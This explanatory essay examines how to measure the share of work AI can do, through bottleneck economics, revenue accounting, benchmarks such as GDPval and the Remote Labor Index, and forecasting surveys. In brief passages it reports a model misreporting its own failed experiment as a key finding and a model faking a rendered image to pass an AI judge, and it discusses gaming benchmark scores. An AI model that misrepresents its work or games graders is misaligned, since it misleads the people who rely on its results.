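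Computers are the usual historical example. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a phone now has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s, yet US income per person still grows by about 2% a year. Software is about 2% of GDP, and Jones calculates that an infinite amount of it would make Americans only about 2% richer.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Jones, in which replacing all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, with AI would raise GDP by 19%. The formula gives this figure at σ = 0.2 if nobody changes tasks. If everyone whose work became free moved to the remaining tasks and was equally productive there, the gain at the same σ would be 138%. Whether displaced workers find useful work therefore matters at least as much here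 as the choice of σ.

### How much to trust the formula

Full redeployment is the least realistic assumption in the formula. An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, and may never be as good at it. The formula also requires the AI to be free, including its chips and electricity. The remaining tasks can't depend on anything in fixed supply, but a farm with twice as many workers still has the same land. The list of tasks also has to stay the same, so nobody invents new products with the labor that AI frees.

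The choice of σ can change the answer by a factor of 100 or more. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* describes a model in which the number of remote workers, including AI ones, grows a thousandfold. Output increases about 300 times if the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person tasks is 10, but only 1.5 to 3 times if it is 0.5. Barnett inferred how easily one kind of task replaces the other from the shift to remote work during the Covid pandemic. That shift is weak evidence that more office work can make up for fewer plumbers, because the people who went remote were doing their usual tasks in a different place.

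In Jones and Tonetti's baseline simulation, output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would be if AI and other automation did not speed up growth. They call their results very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate the pace of past automation. In another of Jones's simulations, machines everywhere improve as fast as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year within about three decades.

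Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that weak links are a large part of why the two groups disagree. But a task is a bottleneck only until AI can do it. If AI learns the remaining tasks quickly, economists could be right about σ and still predict growth much later than it arrives.

### AI does more and its share falls

Bottlenecks also affect the measure itself. Suppose σ is 0.5 and an economy spends $50 of every $100 on tasks that AI can do. If the price of those tasks then falls by 99% relative to other tasks, people use ten times as much of the automated work relative to everything else. Ten times the quantity at a hundredth of the price means that spending on the automated tasks falls to a tenth of spending on the others. The automated share of total spending therefore falls from 50% to about 9%.

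In general, the new share is:

*s* × *p*^(1−σ) ÷ [*s* × *p*^(1−σ) + (1 − *s*)]

| Fall in the price of automated tasks | Their share of spending | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 41% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 24% | 2.3 |
| 99% | 9% | 3.3 |
| 99.9% | 3% | 3.8 |

This is a form of Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has to keep up with what they could earn in jobs where productivity has grown, so haircuts get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. In the example, the tasks that people still do get more expensive in the same way, and they end up with 91% of spending.

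In an extreme scenario from Jones and Tonetti, AI and other machines take over all but a small set of tasks, and labor's share of GDP rises toward 100%. AI's share of value added would approach zero even though AI did nearly everything. Workers could benefit, since they would earn most of the income. Benjamin Jones (2026) makes a related argument, based on falling prices and bottlenecks, in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*.

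Information technology has followed a milder version of this path. Charles Jones shows that its share of US value added has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since 1985, while computers spread to almost every workplace and their prices fell sharply.

A capability threshold based on AI's current share of value added might therefore never be crossed. Suppose a policy takes effect when the share reaches 25%. AI takes over half of the original work in five steps, each covering tasks that made up 10% of spending at the start. At each step, AI initially costs as much as the workers did, and then its price falls by 99% before the next step begins. With σ at 0.5, AI's share peaks at 22% at the start of the fifth step and then drops to 9%, so the policy never takes effect even though AI does half of the original work.

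If σ were 1, the share would stay at 50% whatever happened to the price, and above 1 it would rise as AI got cheaper. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to study how far AI has spread, by comparing AI's share of income with its price. A low share on its own could mean either that few firms use AI or that many use it and pay very little.

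### Fixing the weights

The obvious solution is to fix the weights at a base year before AI got cheap. In the examples above, AI's share would then be 50% once it could do half of the original work, however far its price fell. Jones, Sacher and colleagues use this kind of measure when they describe a scenario in terms of "today's cognitive work".

A base-year share of existing work can't exceed 100%, but valuing AI's output at old AI prices can give absurdly large results. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that AI computing and services contributed about $251 billion to the US economy in 2025, similar to the revenue of the country's airlines. Adjusted for quality and expressed in 2023 dollars, that contribution becomes $31.2 trillion, roughly the size of the entire US economy. The adjustment is so large because the price of AI output of a given quality fell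 by about 94% a year, so what cost $100 in 2023 cost about 36 cents in 2025. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. Korinek and McKelvey also acknowledge that they measure quality with benchmarks, whose link to economic value is uncertain.

The main drawback of fixed weights is that they ignore new kinds of work. Suppose that in 2036 AI can do 90% of the work of 2026, measured by value added, but none of the new kinds of work, which make up 40% of the economy. AI then covers 90% of work by 2026 weights but only 54% by 2036 weights. Quoting only the 90% would give the impression that people had almost nothing left to do.

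Jones and Tonetti avoid adding new tasks to their model by defining the old ones broadly. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. In their model, the plow and the tractor are new procedures for the same task. Broad tasks are convenient for studying growth over a century, but they are harder to score. An evaluator can test whether AI can enter invoices into a spreadsheet, but would struggle to decide whether it can "keep a firm's accounts".

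A threshold could combine the two by fixing its weights and adding new work to the list every few years. Each addition could immediately lower AI's share, so the policy would need to specify in advance whether a threshold still counts as crossed if the share falls back below it.

### More code, but not much more software

Measuring output by value also avoids the simpler mistake of counting how much AI produces. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who were active a year earlier. The table shows average output, as a multiple of what it would have been without AI, for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

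| What the count includes | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If we credit AI with the whole increase, it accounts for 94% of the lines of code, 64% of the commits and 23% of the releases. An AI company could truthfully advertise the 94% figure, while a skeptic could quote the 23%.

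Even the 30% increase in releases may overstate the gain in value. The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Some of these apps may be poor, or users may need time to find the good ones.

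The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the people who review, combine and release the code. Their results fit an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which is low enough to make people a serious bottleneck. At that elasticity, if code accounted for half of the next stage's costs and human effort stayed the same, even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

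The exact numbers are uncertain. People may adopt an AI tool just when they are about to write more code anyway. To check this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found that their commits rose by 23%. This suggests that the bias is much smaller than the 180% increase in commits with AI. The figure for releases comes only from developers who had released something shortly before adopting AI, and the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

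Counting releases doesn't measure value either, because one release might correct a spelling mistake while another launches a product that earns millions. A company could also raise its count by splitting one large update into ten small ones, just as splitting O*NET tasks can raise a share of tasks.

### Revenue, internal prices and circular sales

Revenue has some appeal as a substitute for value added because it reflects what customers pay and is available much sooner than official statistics. But it depends on accounting choices. If a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company that keeps $20, the AI company might report $100 or $80 depending on how it classifies the sale.

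Revenue also leaves out free use. A person who drafts a contract with a free chatbot adds nothing to the AI company's revenue, and GDP may fall if that person would otherwise have paid a lawyer. Korinek and McKelvey partly avoid this problem by estimating AI output from the computing power in use, which includes the computing that serves free users.

Circular sales can inflate revenue without any outside customer. If two AI companies each buy $1 billion of services from the other, their combined revenue rises by $2 billion. Value added removes this increase, because each company subtracts what it bought. It removes less when the purchases count as investment. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. National accounts treat the chips as new equipment and don't subtract their cost from the AI company's value added. Making the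 chips therefore adds to GDP in the year of the sale, even though nobody yet knows whether customers will pay for what the chips produce.

Companies can also move value added between their own divisions, because they choose the price one division charges another (the transfer price). Suppose a retailer produces $100 million of value added and its AI division supplies sales forecasts to its shops. If the shops pay $10 million for the forecasts, AI accounts for 10% of the company's value added (ignoring the AI division's own purchases). If they pay $40 million, it accounts for 40%, although the forecasts and the company's total value added are the same. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold would choose the lower price.

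Renting AI has a similar effect, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. A firm that owns its AI servers counts the income they generate in its own value added. If it rents the same capacity from a cloud company, the payment is an ordinary expense and the value added is counted at the cloud company instead. Bontadini and colleagues point out that official statistics therefore understate AI's role in the industries that use it and overstate the income that belongs to the industries that supply it. The two errors roughly cancel in the national total, so a threshold for the whole economy is less affected than one for a single firm or industry. A narrower threshold would need to add rented AI back to the firm that uses it and value internal sales at the price an outside customer would pay.

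## Tests built from samples of paid work

Estimating what share of hours, wages or value added AI can cover requires deciding which tasks it can do. Most of the studies above relied on raters' judgments or records of use for this. Researchers can instead test AI models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare them. Some recent benchmarks consist of projects that clients bought or tasks that professionals modeled on their own jobs.

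To build a test from samples of paid work, researchers choose which kinds of work to include, collect examples, turn each one into a task that an AI can attempt without asking questions, and decide what counts as success. The score is the percentage of tasks the AI completes successfully. It is evidence about the economy only to the extent that the tasks resemble the work people do.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, named after gross domestic product, covers work chosen by economic size. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay, 44 in all. They counted an occupation as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a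 year, a little under 30% of US wages, judging by the wage total used in the Iceberg Index.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

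The published scores come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. An expert in the occupation sees the request and ranks two or more unlabeled pieces of work, some by AI and some by people. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The headline score is the percentage of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led the 2025 study with 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Newer models would probably score higher.

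The 74% is a share of comparisons, not of GDP, wages or jobs. Each occupation supplies five tasks, so the largest occupation counts no more than the smallest. An AI exactly as good as the experts would score 57%, not 100%, if 14% of comparisons were ties and it won half of the rest.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Most of the final 240 projects came from this source. Each project includes the brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, the original price and the hours it took. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median price was $200, but a few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours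 and about $630.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether it passes. To pass, the AI's version must satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would have to accept it. Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement this high is easy to reach when almost every project fails, since two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time.

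At the launch in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, passed six of the projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports higher rates for newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the top rate in July at 16.1%. The two top rates may differ because only one includes the ten public projects, since 38 of all 240 projects is 15.8% and 37 of the 230 private ones is 16.1%. With so few projects, the margin of error for either figure is nearly five percentage points in each direction. Several stronger models have come out since July.

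Part of the rise comes from a better test setup. In the first round, models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The 2026 models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticized drafts. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of progress because both had this setup, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50.

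### How one model scored 71% and 2.5%

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI. Brand and Burnham compared the two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them | Professionals wrote them, then made them harder for AI | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical result | Text and office files | Short text answers | Designs, videos, 3D models |
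| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Rule for success | An expert prefers it or calls it a tie | An AI judge checks it against a list of facts | As good as the freelancer's, and a client would accept it |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length doesn't seem to fully explain why scores are higher on GDPval. Its tasks are shorter than the RLI's, and Brand and Burnham mention length as a reason for the low RLI scores, but APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three and a score well below GDPval's. Within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so it decided not to calculate time horizons. This fits the nearly flat curve that Mertens and colleagues found for text-based work.

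Clear instructions don't explain much of the gap either, because both tests provide all the necessary information and neither lets the AI ask questions. The instructions do make both tests easier than ordinary office work.

RLI's success rule, which is based on acceptance, can be stricter or more lenient than GDPval's, which is based on preference. If an AI writes a usable report that is slightly worse than the expert's, it loses on GDPval, but an RLI evaluator might pass it, because the failing grade is for work that falls short of the brief or is significantly worse. If both reports contain a serious error and the AI's is better written, the AI's report can win on GDPval even if no client would accept it.

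Whole projects give AI more ways to fail. One Remote Labor Index client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. An AI that got each of the six parts right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole order right only 26% of the time.

The kind of work is probably the main reason for the gap. Evaluators had to be able to inspect RLI projects in a web viewer, so the set includes a lot of design, video and architecture. It leaves out back-end programming, which AI is much better at. In the first round, evaluators rated about 46% of the AI deliverables as poor quality, found 36% incomplete and found corrupted files in 18%. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for charts.

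So neither score describes remote work in general. The United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype* restated the 2.5% score as a claim that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". Mazeika and colleagues encouraged this reading when they wrote that most economically valuable remote work was far beyond the agents they tested. But their projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and they chose those categories partly for ease of evaluation.

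### An average of 82% and no finished tasks

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against a rubric of requirements that they would also apply to an employee's work. Unlike in GDPval, the models had to gather some of the context themselves.

In October 2026 the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, but none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard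 for employees on any task.

These results are compatible because the average gives partial credit and the employee standard does not. In the formula from the first section, the same work gets a can-do score of 0.82 under the average and 0 under the employee standard. The unmet requirements may also be the ones that matter most. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An experiment like this could meet most items on a rubric and still mislead anyone who relied on it.

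The count of zero depends on the standard and on the choice of tasks. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task that involved analyzing a data center. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task before the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch had kept that task, Fable 5.1 could have passed one task instead of none. If researchers keep removing the tasks that AI learns to do, the score can stay at zero while AI takes over more of the work.

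These eleven tasks show that AI can get a high average score while its work is still far from what an employer would accept without changes. They all come from one research organization, Epoch, so they can't represent the economy, or even all of Epoch's work.

### Three headlines from one set of results

Suppose a benchmark has ten projects that are worth $100 and take four hours each, and two that are worth $5,000 and take 100 hours each. AI completes eight of the $100 projects and neither of the $5,000 ones.

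| What the score counts | AI completes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| Hours | 32 | 240 | 13% |
| Dollars | $800 | $11,000 | 7% |

A newspaper could report the same result as AI completing two-thirds of freelance projects or as AI earning only 7% of the money. If AI instead completed only the two expensive projects, they would account for 17% of the projects, 83% of the hours and 91% of the value.

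The RLI's first results show a smaller gap of this kind. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The choice of unit also changed the ranking. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180).

The gap could get much wider as scores rise. Half of the 240 projects cost $200 or less, so an AI that completed only the cheaper half would earn at most $24,000, or 17% of the total. If it completed only the half that took people the least time, it would cover at most 20% of the hours.

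Some benchmarks measure work in dollars from the start. SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, has over 1,400 software tasks from Upwork that paid $1 million in total. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes a similar test with over 1,100 programming tasks, an average estimated price of about $306 and a total value of about $1.6 million. Those figures are inconsistent, since 1,100 tasks at $306 come to about $340,000. It is therefore worth checking how the researchers calculated the total before quoting a dollar score.

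Prices also come from different markets. RLI freelancers earned about $22 an hour on average, so their most difficult work may count for less than a short job by a lawyer. Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than an average RLI project. GDPval values each task using the median US hourly wage for the occupation, which is closer to the wage weights described earlier, but its headline score does not use those values.

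### From a benchmark score to a share of work

It is tempting to multiply GDPval's 74% by the nearly 30% of US wages that its occupations earn, and conclude that AI can do about 21% of US work by pay. That would be a mistake, because people in those occupations also do work that the test leaves out. A better calculation is:

share of wages ≈ occupations' share of wages × fraction of their time spent on work like the test's × fraction of that time AI saves

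The first term is about 29%. Nobody has measured the second, so suppose it is 50%.

The third term depends on how often the AI's work fails and how long it takes to check. Suppose an employer would accept the work 74% of the time, which is generous because the score measures preference. If each seven-hour task takes an hour to check, the earlier formula for checking time gives an average of 1 + 0.26 × 7 = 2.8 hours, a saving of 60%. The result is 29% × 50% × 60%, or about 9% of US wages. If only a fifth of working time resembled the test, instead of half, the result would be about 3.5%.

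These totals leave out anything AI can do in other occupations, so they could be too low for the whole economy. They could also be too high, even for the 44 occupations, if the sample is unrepresentative. GDPval's task writers classified their tasks by O*NET task to get broad coverage, but this method, like a plain count of tasks, doesn't account for how much time people spend on each kind of work.

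Patwardhan and colleagues found that models also did worse on GDPval when the instructions contained less context. A score from complete instructions therefore overstates what AI can do with a manager's vague email, unless someone counts the time spent writing better instructions.

The damage a failure does matters too. A corrupted file is annoying but easy to notice, whereas a wrong figure in an insurance report might cost more than the report itself. If an employer can't predict where failures will occur, someone has to check all the work.

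The RLI includes "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of its projects falls if clients use AI wherever it succeeds more cheaply than a person. In the 12-project example, if AI costs $10 for each of its eight successes, the total falls from $11,000 to $10,280, or 6.5%. This assumes that clients know in advance which eight projects to give to AI.

A client who didn't know which projects AI could complete would have to try it on every project, check the result and hire a freelancer after each failure. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, this saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than 15.8% of the freelancer's price, or about $32 for a $200 project. Each Fable 5 attempt could cost up to $150, although many cost less, so trying it on every small project could easily have cost more than it saved.

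Some work can't be turned into a self-contained test task. GDPval leaves out tasks that require talking to people, private data or a firm's own software. The RLI leaves out tutoring, team projects and search engine optimization, where the client has to wait to see whether the work succeeded. Even a perfect score on both tests would be little evidence of whether AI can do this work. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored very high, the main effect would be that people spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

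### Raising the score without automating more work

As with time horizons, a developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar tasks. The 220 tasks behind GDPval's scores are public, and a company could pay people in the same 44 occupations to write thousands more. The RLI keeps 230 of its projects private, so developers can't train on those directly, but they can still train on similar ones. At the average price the researchers paid, 1,000 similar projects would cost $41,000. The training might make the model better at real freelance work, but probably by less than the score suggests.

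Newer models can also gain an advantage without anyone trying to cheat. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One task is to write an outlook on the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

Appearance can sway human graders. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points, mostly by telling it to check its formatting and other details. Tidy slides have some value, but a company could improve its model's formatting without improving the analysis. The graders may also have recognized some models, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes. Their opinion of a company could then have affected how they graded its work. Apart from any such bias, two experts agreed on only 71% of GDPval comparisons.

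Automated graders are cheaper than human evaluators but can be much less accurate. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge to match human evaluators on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture that didn't match its crude 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model. If a policy set a threshold at 15% of projects, GPT-5.5 would exceed it when graded by the AI judge but fall far short when graded by humans.

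The simplest way to change a score is to change which projects the test includes. If the 12-project example had 28 more $100 projects that AI can do, AI's share of projects would rise from 67% to 90%, and its share of the value from 7% to 26%. Removing easy projects, as Epoch did, lowers the score.

Researchers can have good reasons for choosing an unrepresentative set of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that areas of work should not be chosen by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 areas where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and cybersecurity. It omits government and real estate. This selection is sensible for comparing leading models, but a score of 50% on GDPx would not mean that AI can do the work behind half of GDP or of any other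 total in the national accounts.

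## The unit of work in forecasts

Two questions that seem to describe the same event can produce forecasts decades apart. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

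### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues sent most questions to a random subset of participants, so 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves.

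The gap seen in 2023 had already appeared in the first survey of the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes that survey, which had 352 participants.

| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In principle the unit shouldn't matter, since a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, unless an occupation is more than its tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some participants may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or assumed that full automation meant employers had adopted the machines,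 despite being instructed otherwise.

The occupation question also came at the end of a series, after participants had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. This may well be the most important difference, since people who have just thought of the hardest occupation to automate are likely to give a later date for all occupations. Epoch AI reports that in the 2022 survey the median forecast was 10 years for truck drivers and retail salespeople but 80 years for the occupation participants named as among the last. A future survey could test this by asking people to name the hardest task before they answer the question about tasks.

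Forecasts also changed with wording unrelated to the unit. When participants chose the year in which the "every task" milestone would have a 50% chance of being met, their combined answer was 17 years away. When they instead gave probabilities for fixed years, the 50% point was 34 years away.

The dates are now mainly of historical interest. The task date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and some of the 2026 forecasts described below give dates about two decades earlier still.

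### Surveys that used a percentage

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked attendees at three machine learning conferences in 2018 what share of human tasks AI could automate. According to Epoch AI, participants thought the share was already about 20% and would reach about 60% in ten years. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* reports that they saw an even chance of the share reaching 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50.

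The 60% forecast for 2028 will be hard to check because the survey didn't define "automatable" or say what the percentages measured. Participants' ten-year forecasts ranged from 10% to 100%. Some of that range probably reflects real disagreement about AI, and some may come from participants interpreting the question differently.

A 2019 survey defined human-level machine intelligence much more specifically, with a unit, a cutoff, a data source, a base year and a standard of quality. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the survey's definition as machines collectively being able to perform over 90% of economically relevant tasks (those in O*NET) better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

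The definition still doesn't weight the tasks or limit what the machines may cost. With a list of about 18,800 tasks, AI could fail at nearly 1,900 and still meet the definition, even if those tasks fill most people's days. Suppose AI can do everything in the 100-worker economy except two of the care workers' three long tasks, which take equal time. It can then do 90% of tasks, but those tasks account for only 70% of hours.

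### How growth and takeoff models use a share

Unlike surveys, which produce a date, takeoff models estimate how AI gets from doing some work to doing all of it. Davidson's 2023 model measures takeoff from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, explains the feedback loop in Davidson's model. Davidson estimates the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) needed for full automation, and the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation. As AI automates more of the tasks in hardware and software research, that research speeds up. The resulting better chips and algorithms raise effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. An error in the share of tasks automated therefore affects the speed of all later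 progress in the model.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the model's median forecast is the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds a similar relationship into a model of the whole economy. It orders all tasks by how much effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do them. If the largest training run is big enough for the easiest 20% of tasks, AI can automate them at the lowest running cost.

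A developer can also automate somewhat harder tasks by spending more computing power each time the AI does them. For a task that needs more training compute than the largest run provides, running costs rise by this factor:

cost multiplier = (training compute the task needs ÷ compute in the largest training run)^*m*

Suppose *m* is 2 and the highest multiplier allowed is 100. AI can then do tasks that need up to ten times as much training compute as the largest training run, but the hardest of these tasks cost 100 times as much to run as they would with a big enough model. The share of tasks AI can automate therefore depends on both the trained model and the permitted running cost.

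The unit matters less in GATE because every task contributes to output in the same way and starts with the same amount of labor. So 20% of tasks is also 20% of hours and, if pay matches what work adds to output, 20% of wages. These assumptions make the model much easier to solve, but they don't hold in the real economy. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model's list of tasks never changes and that the model doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive work.

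### Twenty percent of what?

The 100-worker economy shows what happens without that equality. Suppose AI learns one group of tasks a year, in the order shown. The percentages are running totals based on the original hours and pay.

| Year | What AI learns | Tasks | Hours | Entire jobs | Wages | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five of the engineers' tasks | 25% | 12% | 0% | 28% | 17% |
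| 2 | Care workers' records | 35% | 17% | 0% | 31% | 18% |
| 3 | All of the clerks' tasks | 60% | 47% | 30% | 54% | 32% |
| 4 | The engineers' other tasks | 85% | 55% | 50% | 72% | 43% |
| 5 | The care workers' other tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

AI passes 20% in year 1 if the forecaster counts tasks or wages, but only in year 3 if the forecaster counts hours, jobs or value added. Going from 20% to 100% takes four years by tasks or wages and two years by hours or jobs. By value added, AI never reaches 100%, because its share can't pass 60%. Two forecasters who agree on every row of the table could still disagree about whether takeoff is fast if they use different units.

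A mismatch of units can also distort a model's inputs. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold each year, and going from 20% to 100% automation takes 10,000 times as much compute if automation is measured by tasks, but only 100 times as much if it is measured by hours. A modeler who asked experts about tasks and then used their answer as a share of hours would make takeoff look twice as long as it is. If AI learned long, badly paid work first, the same mistake would make takeoff look too short.

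Weighting by value is the most natural choice for a growth model, because the bottleneck formula described earlier takes cost shares as its input. It is much less convenient for a survey, since few AI researchers know what share of the economy's value a task represents.

### Milestones that avoid a percentage

The AI Futures Project now focuses on when AI could replace particular groups of workers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. By an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

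In November 2026, all the forecasters expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic.

The forecasters don't explicitly say why these two milestones avoid a percentage, but there are good reasons to avoid one. Their model predicts how fast AI improves AI, so the relevant work happens inside AI companies, and whether AI can do a care worker's job makes little difference to the forecast. Comparing two teams also includes work that no task list mentions, and it doesn't require assigning weights to tasks.

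The drawback is that no company is likely to have to choose between its engineers and its AI. A company can keep both, and may do so for years after the Automated Coder arrives, so employment data won't show when AI reached the milestone. Someone has to judge which the company would have preferred to keep.

The project's broader milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2025, AI Futures Project defined this more exactly as an AI that could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs if it had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once with half of the country's AI computing power. If the US had 40 million remote jobs, the AI would have to be able to do any of 38 million, but only about 4 million at a time.

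Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that this AI will arrive before 2028, and describe it as able to automate "all white-collar work". This description is looser than the 2025 one. It has no 5% allowance and seems to include white-collar work that people do in person, such as running a school. Anyone betting on the forecast would need to know which description applied.

### Converting a speedup into a share

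A percentage of work is also implicit in the way the group dates the Automated Coder. Its preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If AI saves a share *x* of the time that a piece of work takes, then:

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)

An uplift of 2 means that AI saves half of the time. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the Automated Coder is an uplift of 20, or 95% of the time saved, while the group's full model gives 32, or about 97%. The two percentages are nearly the same, but engineers get 60% more done with an uplift of 32 than with 20. A share of work is a poor scale near the top because large differences in output change it by only a few percentage points. Converting uplift to time saved assumes that engineers do the same mix of work as before, so it is only a rough guide.

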